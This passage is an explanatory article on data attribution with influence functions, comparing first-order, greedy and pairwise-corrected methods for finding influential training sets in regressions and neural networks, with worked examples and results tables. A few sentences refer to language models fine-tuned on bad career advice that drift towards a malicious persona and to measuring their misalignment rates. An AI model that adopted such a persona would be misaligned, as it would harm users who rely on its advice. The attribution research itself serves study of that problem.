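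When allowed one deletion, the first-order search chose an ordinary point. The predicted and refitted slopes were both 0.999, so it failed in both senses. The greedy first-order search failed too, because it makes the same choice when deleting only one point. FH-Gurobi without the warm start selected the outlier and 62 ordinary points, despite the limit of one. Additive One-Exact, its greedy version, NetApprox and the warm-started FH-Gurobi all found the outlier.

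A line through the origin shows why the influence score fails. Suppose that the ordinary points alone give a slope of b, that their squared x-values add up to S, and that the outlier lies at (λ, λ). Then

influence score of the outlier = (1 − b) Sλ² / (S + λ²)²

true drop in the slope on removing it = (1 − b) λ² / (S + λ²)

As λ grows, the true drop approaches 1 − b, which is 2 in this test, while the score shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/λ². The outlier pulls the line so close to itself that its residual, the vertical gap between point and line, almost disappears. It also supplies nearly all the curvature, so the formula divides that tiny residual by a huge number. Huang and colleagues moved the outlier outwards and recorded the scores, this time for a line with an intercept:

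| Both coordinates of the outlier | Its influence score | True drop in slope | Highest score among ordinary points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.172 | 0.190 | 0.0034 |
| 100 | 0.164 | 1.85 | 0.00011 |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 2.03 | 0.0000006 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000000002 | 2.03 | 0.000000008 |

At a distance of 10 the estimate is close to the truth. At 100 it predicts that removing the outlier will lower the slope from about 0.8 to about 0.65, but the slope really falls to about −1. The outlier still has the highest score, so an analyst who deletes it and refits will see the sign change. The selection goes wrong only somewhere beyond 10,000. Few real outliers lie that many standard deviations from the rest of the data, so this failure with re-run should be rare, and a scatter plot would reveal the cause at once. Failures without re-run begin at much smaller distances.

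An ordinary point can score higher than the outlier because of the intercept. The outlier shifts the average x-value to about 1,000, so every ordinary point lies about 1,000 from the average, and one with a residual of 7.65 scores higher than the outlier. When Huang and colleagues fitted the line without an intercept, the first-order search selected the outlier. With more than one predictor, the problem can arise even without an intercept. Huang and colleagues prove that the outlier's score still goes to zero in this case, but an ordinary point's score can converge to a nonzero value, such as 0.018 in their three-point example.

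### Ten points that hide one another

In Simpson's paradox, a trend that holds within each of several groups reverses in the pooled data. Huang and colleagues placed 1,000 points around the origin and ten more around (25, 15). The slope within each group is about −1, but a line fitted to all the points has a slope of 0.52 because it has to rise from one group to the other. Deleting the ten points, 1% of the data, changes the slope to −0.99.

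The first-order search selected eight of the ten responsible points and two ordinary ones. It predicted a slope of 0.462, but refitting gave 0.279, so it again failed in both senses. Additive One-Exact did no better, predicting 0.456 with the same refitted slope. Both greedy searches, NetApprox and the warm-started FH-Gurobi selected exactly the right ten points. Without the warm start, FH-Gurobi selected 122 points.

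The third constructed case is poorly conditioned, meaning that most of the data barely determine a slope. In it, 1,000 points have nearly identical x-values, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, and much larger vertical noise. Ten more points lie around (−1, −9). The slope is 7.40 with those ten points and −1.04 without them. The first-order search predicted 6.72 and Additive One-Exact predicted 6.67, but refitting gave 5.38 for both. The four methods that succeeded in the Simpson's paradox case also succeeded here, while FH-Gurobi without the warm start selected 1,001 of the 1,010 points. The negative slope means little, because its standard error is about 1 and Huang and colleagues generated the 1,000 points with no trend. But the steep positive slope in the full data depends entirely on the ten added points.

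Additive One-Exact uses the exact effect of deleting each point on its own, but it still fails here because of masking, where one influential point hides another so that neither looks important alone. Huang and colleagues prove an extreme case for fitting a line through the origin. Two points lie at (λ, λ) and (λ, λ + c), and the rest of the data alone would give a slope of b. As λ grows, the sum of the effects of removing each point alone tends to zero, but the effect of removing both tends to 1 − b.

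For example, let the two points be (1,000, 1,000) and (1,000, 1,010), and let the other points have a slope of −1 and squared x-values that sum to 1,000.

| Points removed | Slope after refitting |
|---|---|
| None | 1.004 |
| Upper point only | 0.998 |
| Lower point only | 1.008 |
| Both | −1.000 |

The separate effects are a drop of 0.006 and a rise of 0.004, which add up to a drop of 0.002. Removing both points together lowers the slope by 2.004, about a thousand times more. Either point is enough to hold the line in place, so deleting one changes almost nothing. A search that ranks points separately will not select the lower point, because removing it alone raises the slope. Something similar probably explains the two ordinary points in the Simpson's paradox case. The fitted line passes close to the group of ten, and chance is likely to put a few of those points below it.

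Correcting for leverage does not solve this, because similar points share their leverage. Each of the two points in the example has a leverage of about 0.5, so the correction only doubles its estimated effect. Ten nearly identical points can each have a leverage of at most 0.1, so the correction increases each estimated effect by at most 11%. That is why the correction moved the prediction in the Simpson's paradox case only from 0.462 to 0.456.

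### Removing one point at a time

Greedy refitting deals with masking by updating the scores after each deletion. Statisticians have used stepwise procedures of this kind to find outliers since at least 1980, and Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma applied one to influential sets in 2021. Its exact version repeats four steps:

1. For every remaining point, compute how far the coefficient would move if that point alone were missing.
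2. Delete the point with the largest effect in the chosen direction.
3. Refit the regression.
4. Stop if the sign has changed or the allowance has run out. Otherwise return to step 1.

In the two-point example, this procedure deletes the upper point first, although the slope falls only to 0.998. The lower point then determines the line alone, with a leverage of 0.999, and its exact effect rises to 2. The procedure deletes it next, and the slope becomes −1.

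Rescoring with influence scores is less reliable because the last member of a group, once the others have been removed, can be a single distant outlier with almost no residual. Huang and colleagues built a case in which this prevents the greedy first-order search from identifying the last of ten outlying points, while the exact version of the search succeeds.

The price is one refit for every deletion. On simulated data with 75,000 points and 50 predictors, Huang and colleagues measured these times on a personal computer:

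| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| First-order search | 0.03 seconds |
| Additive One-Exact | 0.05 seconds |
| Greedy first-order search | 63 seconds |
| Greedy One-Exact | 76 seconds |
| FH-Gurobi | 238 seconds |
| NetApprox | 1 hour |

The warm-started FH-Gurobi took over an hour with only ten predictors. Greedy One-Exact is fast here because linear regression has a formula for the exact effect of deleting a point. For most other models, step 1 would require refitting the model separately for every remaining point.

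### Genes, swimming pools and sparrows

Huang and colleagues also found failures in real data. They regressed the activity of one gene, Gad1, on that of another, Vip, in 65,539 measurements from the visual cortex of mice, only about 330 (0.5%) of which showed any Vip activity. For the Ames Housing data, they regressed sale price on swimming pool area, after discarding many houses without pools so that three houses would make up about 1% of the remaining 340. The last dataset contains body measurements of saltmarsh sparrows, for which they examined the coefficient on head length in a regression that also included wing and beak length.

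| Data | Original coefficient | First-order prediction | Refit after first-order search | Refit after greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity | 0.536 | 0.451 | 0.355 | −0.003 |
| House prices | 207.78 | 67.93 | 39.76 | −6.67 |
| Sparrows | −0.69 | −0.401 | 0.399 | 0.399 |

For the genes, the first-order search used its full allowance of 656 measurements without changing the sign, whereas greedy refitting changed it with only 172, or 0.26% of the data. The resulting coefficient is practically zero, so the positive association can disappear, but this doesn't show that the true association is negative. For the houses, the first-order search selected the wrong three. Additive One-Exact also failed on both datasets.

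In the sparrow data, by contrast, the first-order search picked the right bird but underestimated its effect, which would mislead only an analyst who skipped the refit. The methods designed for linear regression did worse here. NetApprox deleted a bird that made no difference, and both versions of FH-Gurobi selected four birds, more than 1% of the sample. The decisive record could be a typing mistake, a bird of another species or a correct measurement. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025), which also analyses sparrow measurements, derives how much influence the most influential set should have by chance, so an analyst can test whether a given set has more.

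Greedy One-Exact was the only method to pass all six tests. The tests do not measure how often the other methods fail in practice, because Huang and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the sizes of two of the real datasets. On two further datasets, about rainforest shrubs and forest trees, every method found the responsible points once the analyst refitted the model. In all the failures with several outliers, the responsible points had much higher leverage than the rest, unlike the households in the Mexican microcredit trial. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the data and the leverages as well as running Greedy One-Exact.

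### Where greedy refitting fails

Hu and colleagues point out that greedy refitting misses the most influential set when the most influential single point does not belong to it, because the method deletes that point first and cannot restore it. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) illustrates this with five points. The greedy search for the most influential three starts with the point that has the most influence alone, but the correct three are other points that are influential only together.

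A search can also miss a tight group from the start. Huang and colleagues placed ten outliers almost exactly on top of one another, with the fitted line running through them. Every residual in the group is then close to zero and no leverage exceeds 0.1, so ordinary points score higher and both greedy searches fail. Moitra and Rohatgi had used a similar construction, in which greedy refitting removed up to 30 times as many points as necessary. These examples are highly artificial. Every point outside the group has the same x-value, so deleting the group leaves data that cannot determine a slope.

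But greedy refitting also fails on real data when the analyst may delete a large share of it. Moitra and Rohatgi estimated how house values in 506 districts of Boston depend on zoning for large plots, allowing for crime. Greedy refitting deleted 90% of the districts before the effect disappeared, although deleting 27% was enough. Those 27% were the only districts with any such zoning, and all of them had very little crime. This does not contradict Huang and colleagues, who allowed at most 1% of the data to be deleted, because Moitra and Rohatgi proved that removing the effect in the Boston data requires deleting at least 8%.

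Konrad and Kuschnig have since found a way to avoid greedy choices for a single coefficient. Removing a set of points lowers the slope by exactly

(sum of x × residual over the removed points) / (sum of x² over the remaining points),

with residuals from the original fit. Their algorithm gives each point the score x × residual + ηx², where η starts at zero, and selects the highest-scoring points up to the allowed number. It then sets η to the drop in slope that removing them would cause, rescores every point, and repeats until the selection no longer changes. The first pass is the first-order ranking. Later passes also give credit for the curvature that a point supplies.

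In the two-point example, the first pass selects the upper point and an ordinary one. Removing both would lower the slope by about 0.006. Setting η = 0.006 adds about 6,000 to the score of each point at x = 1,000, which raises the lower point's score from about −4,000 to 2,000. The second pass therefore selects both distant points and gives the correct drop of 2.004. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the algorithm always ends with the best set of the given size. The proof covers one coefficient, with the adjustment for the intercept and any other predictors held fixed. Selecting 100,000 points out of a million took less than 0.2 seconds.

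When Konrad and Kuschnig compared their exact sets with greedy ones, the greedy sets usually had nearly as large an effect but often contained different points. In the Mongolian microcredit trial, an early choice led the greedy search for reductions in the estimated effect to worse sets, and the gap widened as it deleted more households, even though the data weren't constructed to make it fail. A nearly optimal set is usually enough for an economist who only wants to know whether a conclusion is fragile, but a developer who wants to know which training examples are responsible has more reason to worry, because two quite different sets can have almost the same effect.

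### From regression lines to language models

Parts of this analysis apply to any model trained by minimising a smooth loss. In a language model, an example's gradient plays the role of the residual, and it shrinks as the model learns the example. A low influence score can therefore mean that an example is irrelevant or that the model has learned it thoroughly. Masking can also happen in models that don't fit a straight line. If several pieces of career advice teach the same lesson, removing one may change little because the others still teach it. How strongly this happens in a given model has to be measured.

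Evidence for rescoring beyond linear regression is limited but encouraging. Hu and colleagues compared one-pass selection with greedy refitting, which rescores the remaining points after each deletion, in a logistic regression and in a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits. Greedy refitting found sets with larger average effects at every size they tested. For the neural network, they averaged results over five trained models to reduce the effect of chance, which required five times as many retrainings.

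For a language model, selecting a fifth of the 5,900 career-advice examples in this way would take 1,180 fine-tuning runs, done one after another. At ten minutes a run, one search would take about eight days. Using exact effects instead of influence scores would take more than six million runs.

The distant outlier is a much looser analogy for language models. In linear regression, a point can lie any distance from the others, and its leverage depends only on the predictors. A language model predicts probabilities, so the gap between a token's predicted probability and the actual outcome can never exceed 1, and one short text among thousands is unlikely to control the fit almost alone. Huang and colleagues list models with limited residuals and models with many predictors among the cases that still need study. They argue that failures in such a simple setting are a reason to suspect failures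 in more complex ones until somebody shows otherwise.

The success of greedy refitting may not carry over to misalignment rates either. Huang and colleagues tested whether deleting 1% of the data changes a sign, but a misalignment rate cannot change sign. Paulo and colleagues also removed a fifth of their examples at a time, which is closer to the 27% in the Boston data, where greedy refitting went badly wrong.

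## How do training examples interact, and can the estimate account for it?

The first-order estimate for removing a group is always the sum of the estimates for its members. Any smooth function of the weights resembles a sloping plane near its starting point, and on a plane the change in height from two steps together is the sum of the changes from each step alone. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, stress that this additivity comes from the approximation, not from retraining. The true f is curved, so the effect of removing an example depends on which others have already been removed.

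Two training texts are redundant if either is enough to teach a model a fact. Removing one changes nothing, but removing both loses the fact, so the sum of the separate effects underestimates the effect of removing both. If a developer is instead deciding whether to add both texts to a dataset that lacks them, the sum overestimates their combined effect because it counts the fact twice. Both errors are reversed when the model needs both texts to learn the fact.

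Selecting the highest-scoring examples as a group assumes that their effects add up. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) calls this the "rank-and-pick" rule and criticizes it for ignoring all interactions between examples. But in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that summed scores correlated surprisingly well with the true effects of many kinds of groups in real datasets, even where the sums were far from the actual size of those effects. They also showed mathematically that this correlation need not hold in general.

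### The exact effect of removing a group

Linear regression has an exact formula for removing a group, which makes it possible to see what the sum leaves out. Hu and colleagues take the model's prediction at one chosen input as the behaviour φ. For each removed point i, let rᵢ be its residual and aᵢ the rate at which φ rises when the point's y-value rises. With these numbers collected into lists a and r,

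first-order estimate of the change in φ = −aᵀr

true change in φ = −aᵀ(I − M)⁻¹r

Here I is the identity matrix, and M has one row and one column for each removed point. The diagonal of M contains the points' leverages. The other entries are cross-leverages, which measure how much the line rises at one point when the y-value of another point rises.

The list (I − M)⁻¹r contains the removed points' residuals from the line fitted without them. The first-order estimate instead uses their residuals from a line that they have already pulled towards themselves. In the earlier five-point regression, the outlying point lay 2.4 above the line fitted to all five points but 12 above the line through the other four.

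The inverse can also be written as a series:

(I − M)⁻¹ = I + M + M² + M³ + …

The first-order estimate keeps only the I term. Hu and colleagues prove that a second-order approximation keeps I + M, a third-order one I + M + M², and so on. For the outlying point, whose leverage is 0.8, the successive estimates of the drop in slope are 0.48, 0.86 and 1.17, and the estimate needs 21 terms to come within 1% of the true 2.4.

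Additive One-Exact sums the exact effects of single removals. This amounts to keeping the diagonal of M and setting the cross-leverages to zero, so the estimate is exact if the cross-leverages are zero. Hu and colleagues prove that a single nonzero cross-leverage can make it choose the wrong pair of points.

### Amplification

Amplification occurs when removing a group has a much larger effect than the separate removals add up to. The simplest case is a set of identical copies. If each copy has leverage h, removing c of them has

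c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. With a leverage of 0.3, removing two copies has 3.5 times the effect of removing one, and removing three has 21 times.

The table describes a dataset with three such copies, and its values are multiples of the first-order estimate for one copy. The last column shows the effect of adding more copies to that dataset, which moves φ in the opposite direction.

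| Number of copies | First-order sum | Sum of exact single removals | Second-order estimate for removal | True effect of removal | True effect of adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.43 | 1.3 | 1.43 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.86 | 3.2 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.29 | 5.7 | 30 | 1.58 |

Together, the three copies supply 90% of the curvature that resists changes to the fit, so removing one has less effect while the others remain. Each added copy moves the line less than the one before because the line is already closer to it. Summing the first-order estimates for individual copies therefore underestimates the effect of removing them together and overestimates the effect of adding more.

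Greedy refitting accounts for amplification only if its first deletion comes from the right group of examples. Suppose that removing one copy of example A lowers φ by 1 and removing both copies lowers it by 3.5. Removing one copy of example B, which has a leverage of only 0.05, lowers φ by 1.2, and removing both lowers it by 2.5. If A and B have no cross-leverage, a greedy search that deletes two examples starts with B, because 1.2 is more than 1. Removing the second copy of B would then lower φ by 1.3, while removing a copy of A would still lower it by only 1, so the search deletes B again and misses the larger reduction from removing both copies of A. Hu and colleagues prove that greedy refitting fails in a general version of this case.

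### Cancellation

In cancellation, removing a second high-scoring point undoes part of the effect of removing the first. Five points on the curve y = x² can produce it: (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). The least-squares line fitted to them is flat at height 2. Let φ be the line's height at x = 0.5, and suppose an analyst may delete up to two points to make φ as low as possible.

| Points removed | First-order prediction of φ | φ after refitting |
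|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| (2, 4) | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| (−2, 4) | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| (2, 4) and (−2, 4) | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| (2, 4) and (1, 1) | 1.65 | −1.33 |

Both end points lie above the line, so removing either one lowers φ, and no other single deletion does. A search that ranks points by their individual effects therefore deletes both ends, even if it calculates those effects exactly. But once the right-hand point is deleted, the left-hand point tilts the line downwards to the right, which keeps φ low. Deleting the left-hand point as well makes the line flat again and raises φ from 0.50 to 0.67.

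Greedy refitting avoids this mistake. After deleting (2, 4), it rescores the remaining points. Deleting (−2, 4) would now raise φ, so it deletes (1, 1) instead. Together, (2, 4) and (1, 1) are the best pair to delete, although deleting (1, 1) alone from the full dataset would have raised φ.

Hu and colleagues prove that, under cancellation, greedy refitting finds the best pair of points to delete in a family of constructed regressions, provided that pair includes the most influential single point. Their proof covers only two deletions, and they note that it isn't clear how to define cancellation for more. They also simulated a dataset of 1,000 points with two clusters of 50 on opposite sides of the true relationship. Greedy refitting and one-pass selection performed about equally well up to 50 deletions, but greedy refitting was clearly better beyond that.

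### Correcting each score separately

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, keep the sum but improve its terms. They start from the Newton step, which predicts the parameter shift from removing a group S as

H₋ₛ⁻¹ × (sum of the removed examples' gradients),

where H₋ₛ is the Hessian of the data that remain. The first-order estimate uses the Hessian of the full dataset instead. The Newton step is exact in linear regression and usually very accurate in logistic regression, but it requires a new matrix inversion for every group. Rubinstein and Hopkins take the Newton step for each example alone and add the results. In linear regression this gives Additive One-Exact. In logistic regression the correction is again 1/(1 − h), with a leverage that also depends on the predicted probability.

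The method was tested on five classification tasks with images, text and sound by removing groups of examples that made up between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. Some groups were random and others contained similar examples. The first-order sum typically understated the effect, while the rescaled sum was close to the result of refitting in most cases. The difference was largest when the model had about as many parameters as training examples, or more, because a single example can then contribute a noticeable share of the curvature.

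This result helps to explain what Koh and colleagues saw. If most examples need about the same correction, the first-order sums are all too small by a similar factor, so their order stays the same. If the corrections differ, the order can be wrong too. In a task of classifying cats and dogs, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the relation between the first-order sum and the true effect depended on how they chose the groups, and some groups with larger predicted effects had smaller true effects.

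Rescaling corrects each example for its own curvature but does not model interactions. The accuracy guarantee assumes that the gradients and curvatures of different examples barely overlap, which is plausible for unrelated examples in a model with many parameters. Copies violate this assumption. In the table above, adding up the exact effects of removing each copy alone gives 4.29, but the true effect of removing them together is 30. Rubinstein and Hopkins also tested the method only on logistic regression.

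### Two kinds of pairwise correction

A second-order estimate adds a term for every pair of examples in the group. There are two ways to derive one, because the first-order estimate treats both the effect of data weights on parameters and the effect of parameters on behaviour as linear.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, correct the first of these. Apart from factors that keep the total data weight constant, their estimate adds

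Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ Hᵢ H⁻¹ ∇Lⱼ

to the first-order sum, where i and j run over the removed examples and Hᵢ is the curvature that example i supplies. Removing example i takes its curvature away, so the parameters move further when example j goes too. In linear regression this corresponds to the M in the series above, and it captures part of the amplification. For the three copies it raises the estimate from 3 to 5.7.

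In logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, this correction helped most with large groups. When Basu and colleagues removed more than 36% of the data at random, the corrected estimate's correlation with the true effects was almost always over 40% higher than the first-order sum's. For groups of examples from the same class, the gain was at least 15% at every size. The correction hardly helped with small random groups. In a neural network with two hidden layers, both estimates were too small and neither correlated significantly with the effects of retraining.

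Heo and colleagues leave the parameter shift as it is and correct the second path, from parameters to behaviour. Let dᵢ = H⁻¹∇Lᵢ be the first-order prediction of how the parameters move when example i goes, and let H_φ be the matrix of second derivatives of φ. Their estimate of the effect of removing a group is

Σᵢ ∇φᵀdᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢᵀ H_φ dⱼ

Adding the same examples changes the sign of every dᵢ and therefore of the first sum. The double sum keeps its sign because it contains two shifts multiplied together. It also takes little compute, since an analyst can add up the shifts of the whole group and evaluate the expression once instead of going through the pairs.

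If φ is a loss, which normally curves upwards, the term for a pair is positive when the two removals push the parameters in similar directions and negative when they push them in opposite directions. For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ and loss θ²/2, and each of two removals raises θ by 1.

- Starting from θ = 1, one removal raises the loss by 1.5, and both raise it by 4. The sum, 3, is too small.
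- Starting from θ = −2, one removal lowers the loss by 1.5, but both lower it by only 2. The sum, again 3, is too large.

The interaction adds 1 to the loss both times. Redundancy therefore makes the sum understate the effect of removal when the examples had been lowering φ. This applies when φ is the model's loss on a harmful answer that the examples taught it. If φ is instead the loss on good answers and the examples had been raising it, the curvature of φ makes the sum overstate the benefit of removing them, while amplification in the parameters tends to make the sum understate it.

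In logistic regression, the pairwise term is positive for two similar inputs with the same label and negative for two similar inputs with different labels. A second, nearly identical picture of a cat gives a classifier little new information, whereas pictures of a cat and a dog that look alike help show where the boundary between the classes lies. In three image classifiers, including two neural networks, the average interaction was lowest between classes that looked alike and highest between examples of the same class.

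Neither correction can replace the other. The slope of a regression line and its height at a chosen input are linear in the parameters, so H_φ is zero. Heo and colleagues' term is therefore zero in every regression example above, however strong the amplification. Only their term works for the training loss. The gradient of that loss is zero at the fitted parameters, so every influence score is zero, as Hu and colleagues point out, and so is Basu and colleagues' correction.

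### Testing the corrections by retraining

Heo and colleagues compared these estimates on six combinations of dataset and model: logistic regression and a small neural network on handwritten digits, the same kind of network on images of clothing and on two regression datasets, and a larger network, ResNet-9, on photographs. For each combination, they formed 50 groups, usually of 400 training examples. Each group contained one random example and the examples whose model outputs were most similar to its own, so the examples in a group were likely to interact strongly. They retrained the model without each group and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and true changes in test loss.

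The first-order sum's correlation ranged from strong on handwritten digits to almost zero in the harder cases. Adding the pairwise term for φ gave the highest correlation in all six cases, with gains of up to 0.67. The correction of Basu and colleagues was unstable, and combining it with the pairwise term either made little difference or reduced the correlation substantially. Heo and colleagues' explanation is that a network's trained parameters need not vary smoothly with the data weights, while its loss does vary smoothly with the parameters.

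A rank correlation measures how well an estimate orders groups by their effects, not how well it predicts the size of those effects. The choice of similar groups also matters. A common benchmark, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), adds up scores over random subsets, and Hu and colleagues suspect it favours methods that happen to fit the additive assumption.

### Choosing data for Llama

Heo and colleagues also used their estimate to choose data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released language model from Meta. They selected 13,534 of about 270,000 instruction-following examples (5%) for each of seven tasks. This tests the effect of adding data, where the first-order sum should overstate the combined effect because examples can be redundant.

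The procedure first fine-tunes the model on a random sample and computes the shifts dᵢ. It then selects examples one at a time, using a score that combines each candidate's own predicted benefit with a penalty for overlapping with the examples already chosen. Updating the scores requires no retraining. Finally, the procedure fine-tunes the original model on the selected examples. The results below are scores out of 100, averaged over five runs.

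| Task | Random selection | First-order scores | With pairwise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 46.75 | 19.35 | 52.69 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | 24.65 | 20.63 | 30.94 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.03 | 88.72 | 90.44 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 56.46 | 48.66 | 63.43 |
| PIQA (common sense) | 77.50 | 77.38 | 79.39 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.85 | 69.52 | 71.17 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 75.76 | 76.92 | 79.87 |
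| Average | 63.00 | 57.31 | 66.85 |

First-order scores did worse than random selection on six of the seven tasks, while selection with the pairwise term did better on all seven. Both methods used the same model and gradients, so the comparison isolates the effect of the interactions. The pairwise step took about 50 seconds per task, and the whole selection took about 31 GPU-hours. On GSM8K, however, choosing texts that resembled the test problems worked even better, and the best such method scored 58.44.

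A smaller experiment suggests why the first-order scores did so badly. When Heo and colleagues selected handwritten digits from a pool of 5,000, the examples with the highest first-order scores came from only a few of the ten digits. A classifier trained on few examples of the other digits cannot recognise them. Adding the pairwise term kept the selection about as varied as a random one. Neither experiment involved removing data from a language model, where the interaction affects the estimate differently.

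Pairwise terms also make it harder to find the most influential group, because it no longer consists of the examples with the highest individual scores. A well-known guarantee for greedy selection requires diminishing returns, and Hu and colleagues show that the second-order estimate for regression generally lacks this property. Basu and colleagues relaxed the search into a continuous problem and found groups with more influence than the top-scoring examples. But they measured that influence with their own second-order estimate, not by retraining, so the comparison favours their method.

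### Interactions among three or more examples

Some interactions appear only when three or more examples are removed together. Suppose three texts each contain the same fact and any one of them is enough to teach it. Removing one or two of the texts changes nothing, so an estimate built from the exact effects of every single and pairwise removal predicts that removing all three will also change nothing. In fact, the model loses the fact when all three are removed.

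Adding pairwise terms can give an estimate the wrong sign. If answering a question requires four facts, each in a different text, then removing any one text makes the model fail the question, a loss of 1. Removing all four also causes a loss of 1, but the additive estimate is 4. Each pair has a joint effect of 1 instead of 2, so the pairwise correction subtracts 1 for each of the six pairs and predicts a loss of −2, which would mean that the model improves.

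Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, study both kinds of case. A datamodel learns to predict a model's behaviour from the results of many retrainings on different subsets of the data, without using derivatives. A linear datamodel gives each part of the data a fixed contribution, and a quadratic one adds pairs. Including all possible interactions among 24 parts would take 2²⁴ coefficients, or nearly 17 million. Heidari and colleagues instead express the behaviour compactly, for example as a sum of a few products:

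Σᵣ Πⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼzⱼ)

Here zⱼ is 1 if part j is in the training data and 0 if not. Each product needs only two numbers per part, but multiplying it out gives interactions of every order. For instance, the question that requires four facts needs only one product, z₁z₂z₃z₄.

Heidari and colleagues tested this on small transformers, the type of network used in language models, which had to combine three arithmetic steps. Different parts of the data taught the same step, so some parts were redundant and others were useful only together. After 1,024 retrainings, one version of the method had 89% less squared error than the linear datamodel. With 512 retrainings, both versions beat every linear, polynomial and kernel-based alternative that had used 1,024. They designed this task to contain strong interactions, and the gain was smaller when they fine-tuned a model on factual associations, where the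 share of variation that the datamodel explained rose from 58% to 67%.

The method needs hundreds of retrainings even for 24 parts. A developer with 5,900 career-advice examples would first have to sort them into a few dozen groups, and the datamodel could not detect interactions between examples in the same group.

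## Does the estimate still hold for neural networks?

The derivation of the influence score assumes that training always finds the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Linear regression normally meets this condition, but neural networks break it in four ways:

- A network's loss has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on where it starts. The formula describes how one minimum moves when a data weight changes, whereas retraining from scratch may end at a different one.
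- Developers often stop training before it reaches any minimum, to save computing time or avoid overfitting. The gradients of the training examples then do not cancel, although the derivation begins by setting their sum to zero.
- The Hessian often has no inverse. A network with more parameters than training examples can usually change some combinations of parameters without changing its training loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, and the formula divides by it.
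- The trained model depends on random starting values and the order of the examples, so the same data weights can produce different behaviour.

Analysts handle the missing inverse by damping, which adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction, so that H⁻¹ becomes (H + λI)⁻¹. With λ = 0.001, an example's pull along a direction with curvature 1 moves the parameters almost exactly as far as it would without damping. Along a flat direction, the same pull moves them 1,000 times as far instead of infinitely far. That distance depends entirely on the analyst's choice of λ, so damping makes the formula computable but doesn't ensure that its result is correct.

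### Early tests on networks

Koh and Liang reported accurate estimates for a small image classifier with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the estimates were also accurate for other networks. They started with a network trained on measurements of iris flowers, which was small enough for them to compute its Hessian exactly. They removed influential examples one at a time, continued training from the fitted parameters, and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones.

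The rank correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, and the correlation was only 0.51 with a damping of 0.001. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

The estimate was generally worse for larger networks. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for a small network and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. The pattern was less clear on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the correlation for ResNet-18 was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15.

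The ImageNet result is hard to interpret because the retraining was unreliable too. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. Removing one of the 1.2 million training images could easily change the loss by less than that. The low correlations therefore do not show whether the formula was wrong or the retraining measured something other than the effect of removing an image.

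### A different question from retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated these possibilities. They changed the retraining procedure one step at a time until it matched what the formula computes:

1. Start from the trained parameters instead of the original starting values.
2. Add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² for moving away from the trained parameters θˢ. Damping is mathematically equivalent to this penalty.
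3. Replace the training loss with one that the trained model already minimises, so that further training changes nothing unless an example is removed.
4. Replace the response to removing the example with its straight-line approximation.
5. Solve the resulting equations approximately, because an exact solution is too expensive.

They measured how much each step changed the model's outputs, using models that ranged from logistic regression to a two-layer language model. In logistic regression, every change was small. In the neural networks, most of the discrepancy came from the new starting point, the penalty and the replacement loss. The straight-line approximation and the approximate solution usually contributed at most a tenth as much. For the language model, which they trained for only ten passes through the data, replacing the loss contributed the most.

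The formula is therefore a fairly accurate answer to the question that remains after step 3, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response. In plain words, it asks how the trained model would change if somebody made it worse at one training example while disturbing everything else as little as possible. The new parameters minimise

average of D(new prediction, current prediction) − ε × loss on the chosen example + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

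D is a Bregman divergence, which is zero when the new prediction matches the current one and grows as the two become more different. For the usual losses, the first term amounts to training on the same data with every label replaced by the model's current prediction. Setting ε to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, corresponds to removing the example.

The table gives rank correlations between the formula's predictions and three measured effects of removing a random handwritten digit.

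| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples per network, so the individual figures are imprecise, but those in the last column are consistently the highest. They argue that the proximal response is still useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the same interpretation for language models.

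However, making a trained model forget an example differs from never having shown it the example, and this difference matters for tracing harmful behaviour. Suppose that a few pieces of bad career advice early in training pushed a model towards a malicious persona, which then shaped how it learned from everything else. The proximal response holds the model's other predictions near their current values, including those that the early examples helped to produce. It could therefore give these examples low scores even if the model would have been harmless without them.

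### Differentiating through the whole training run

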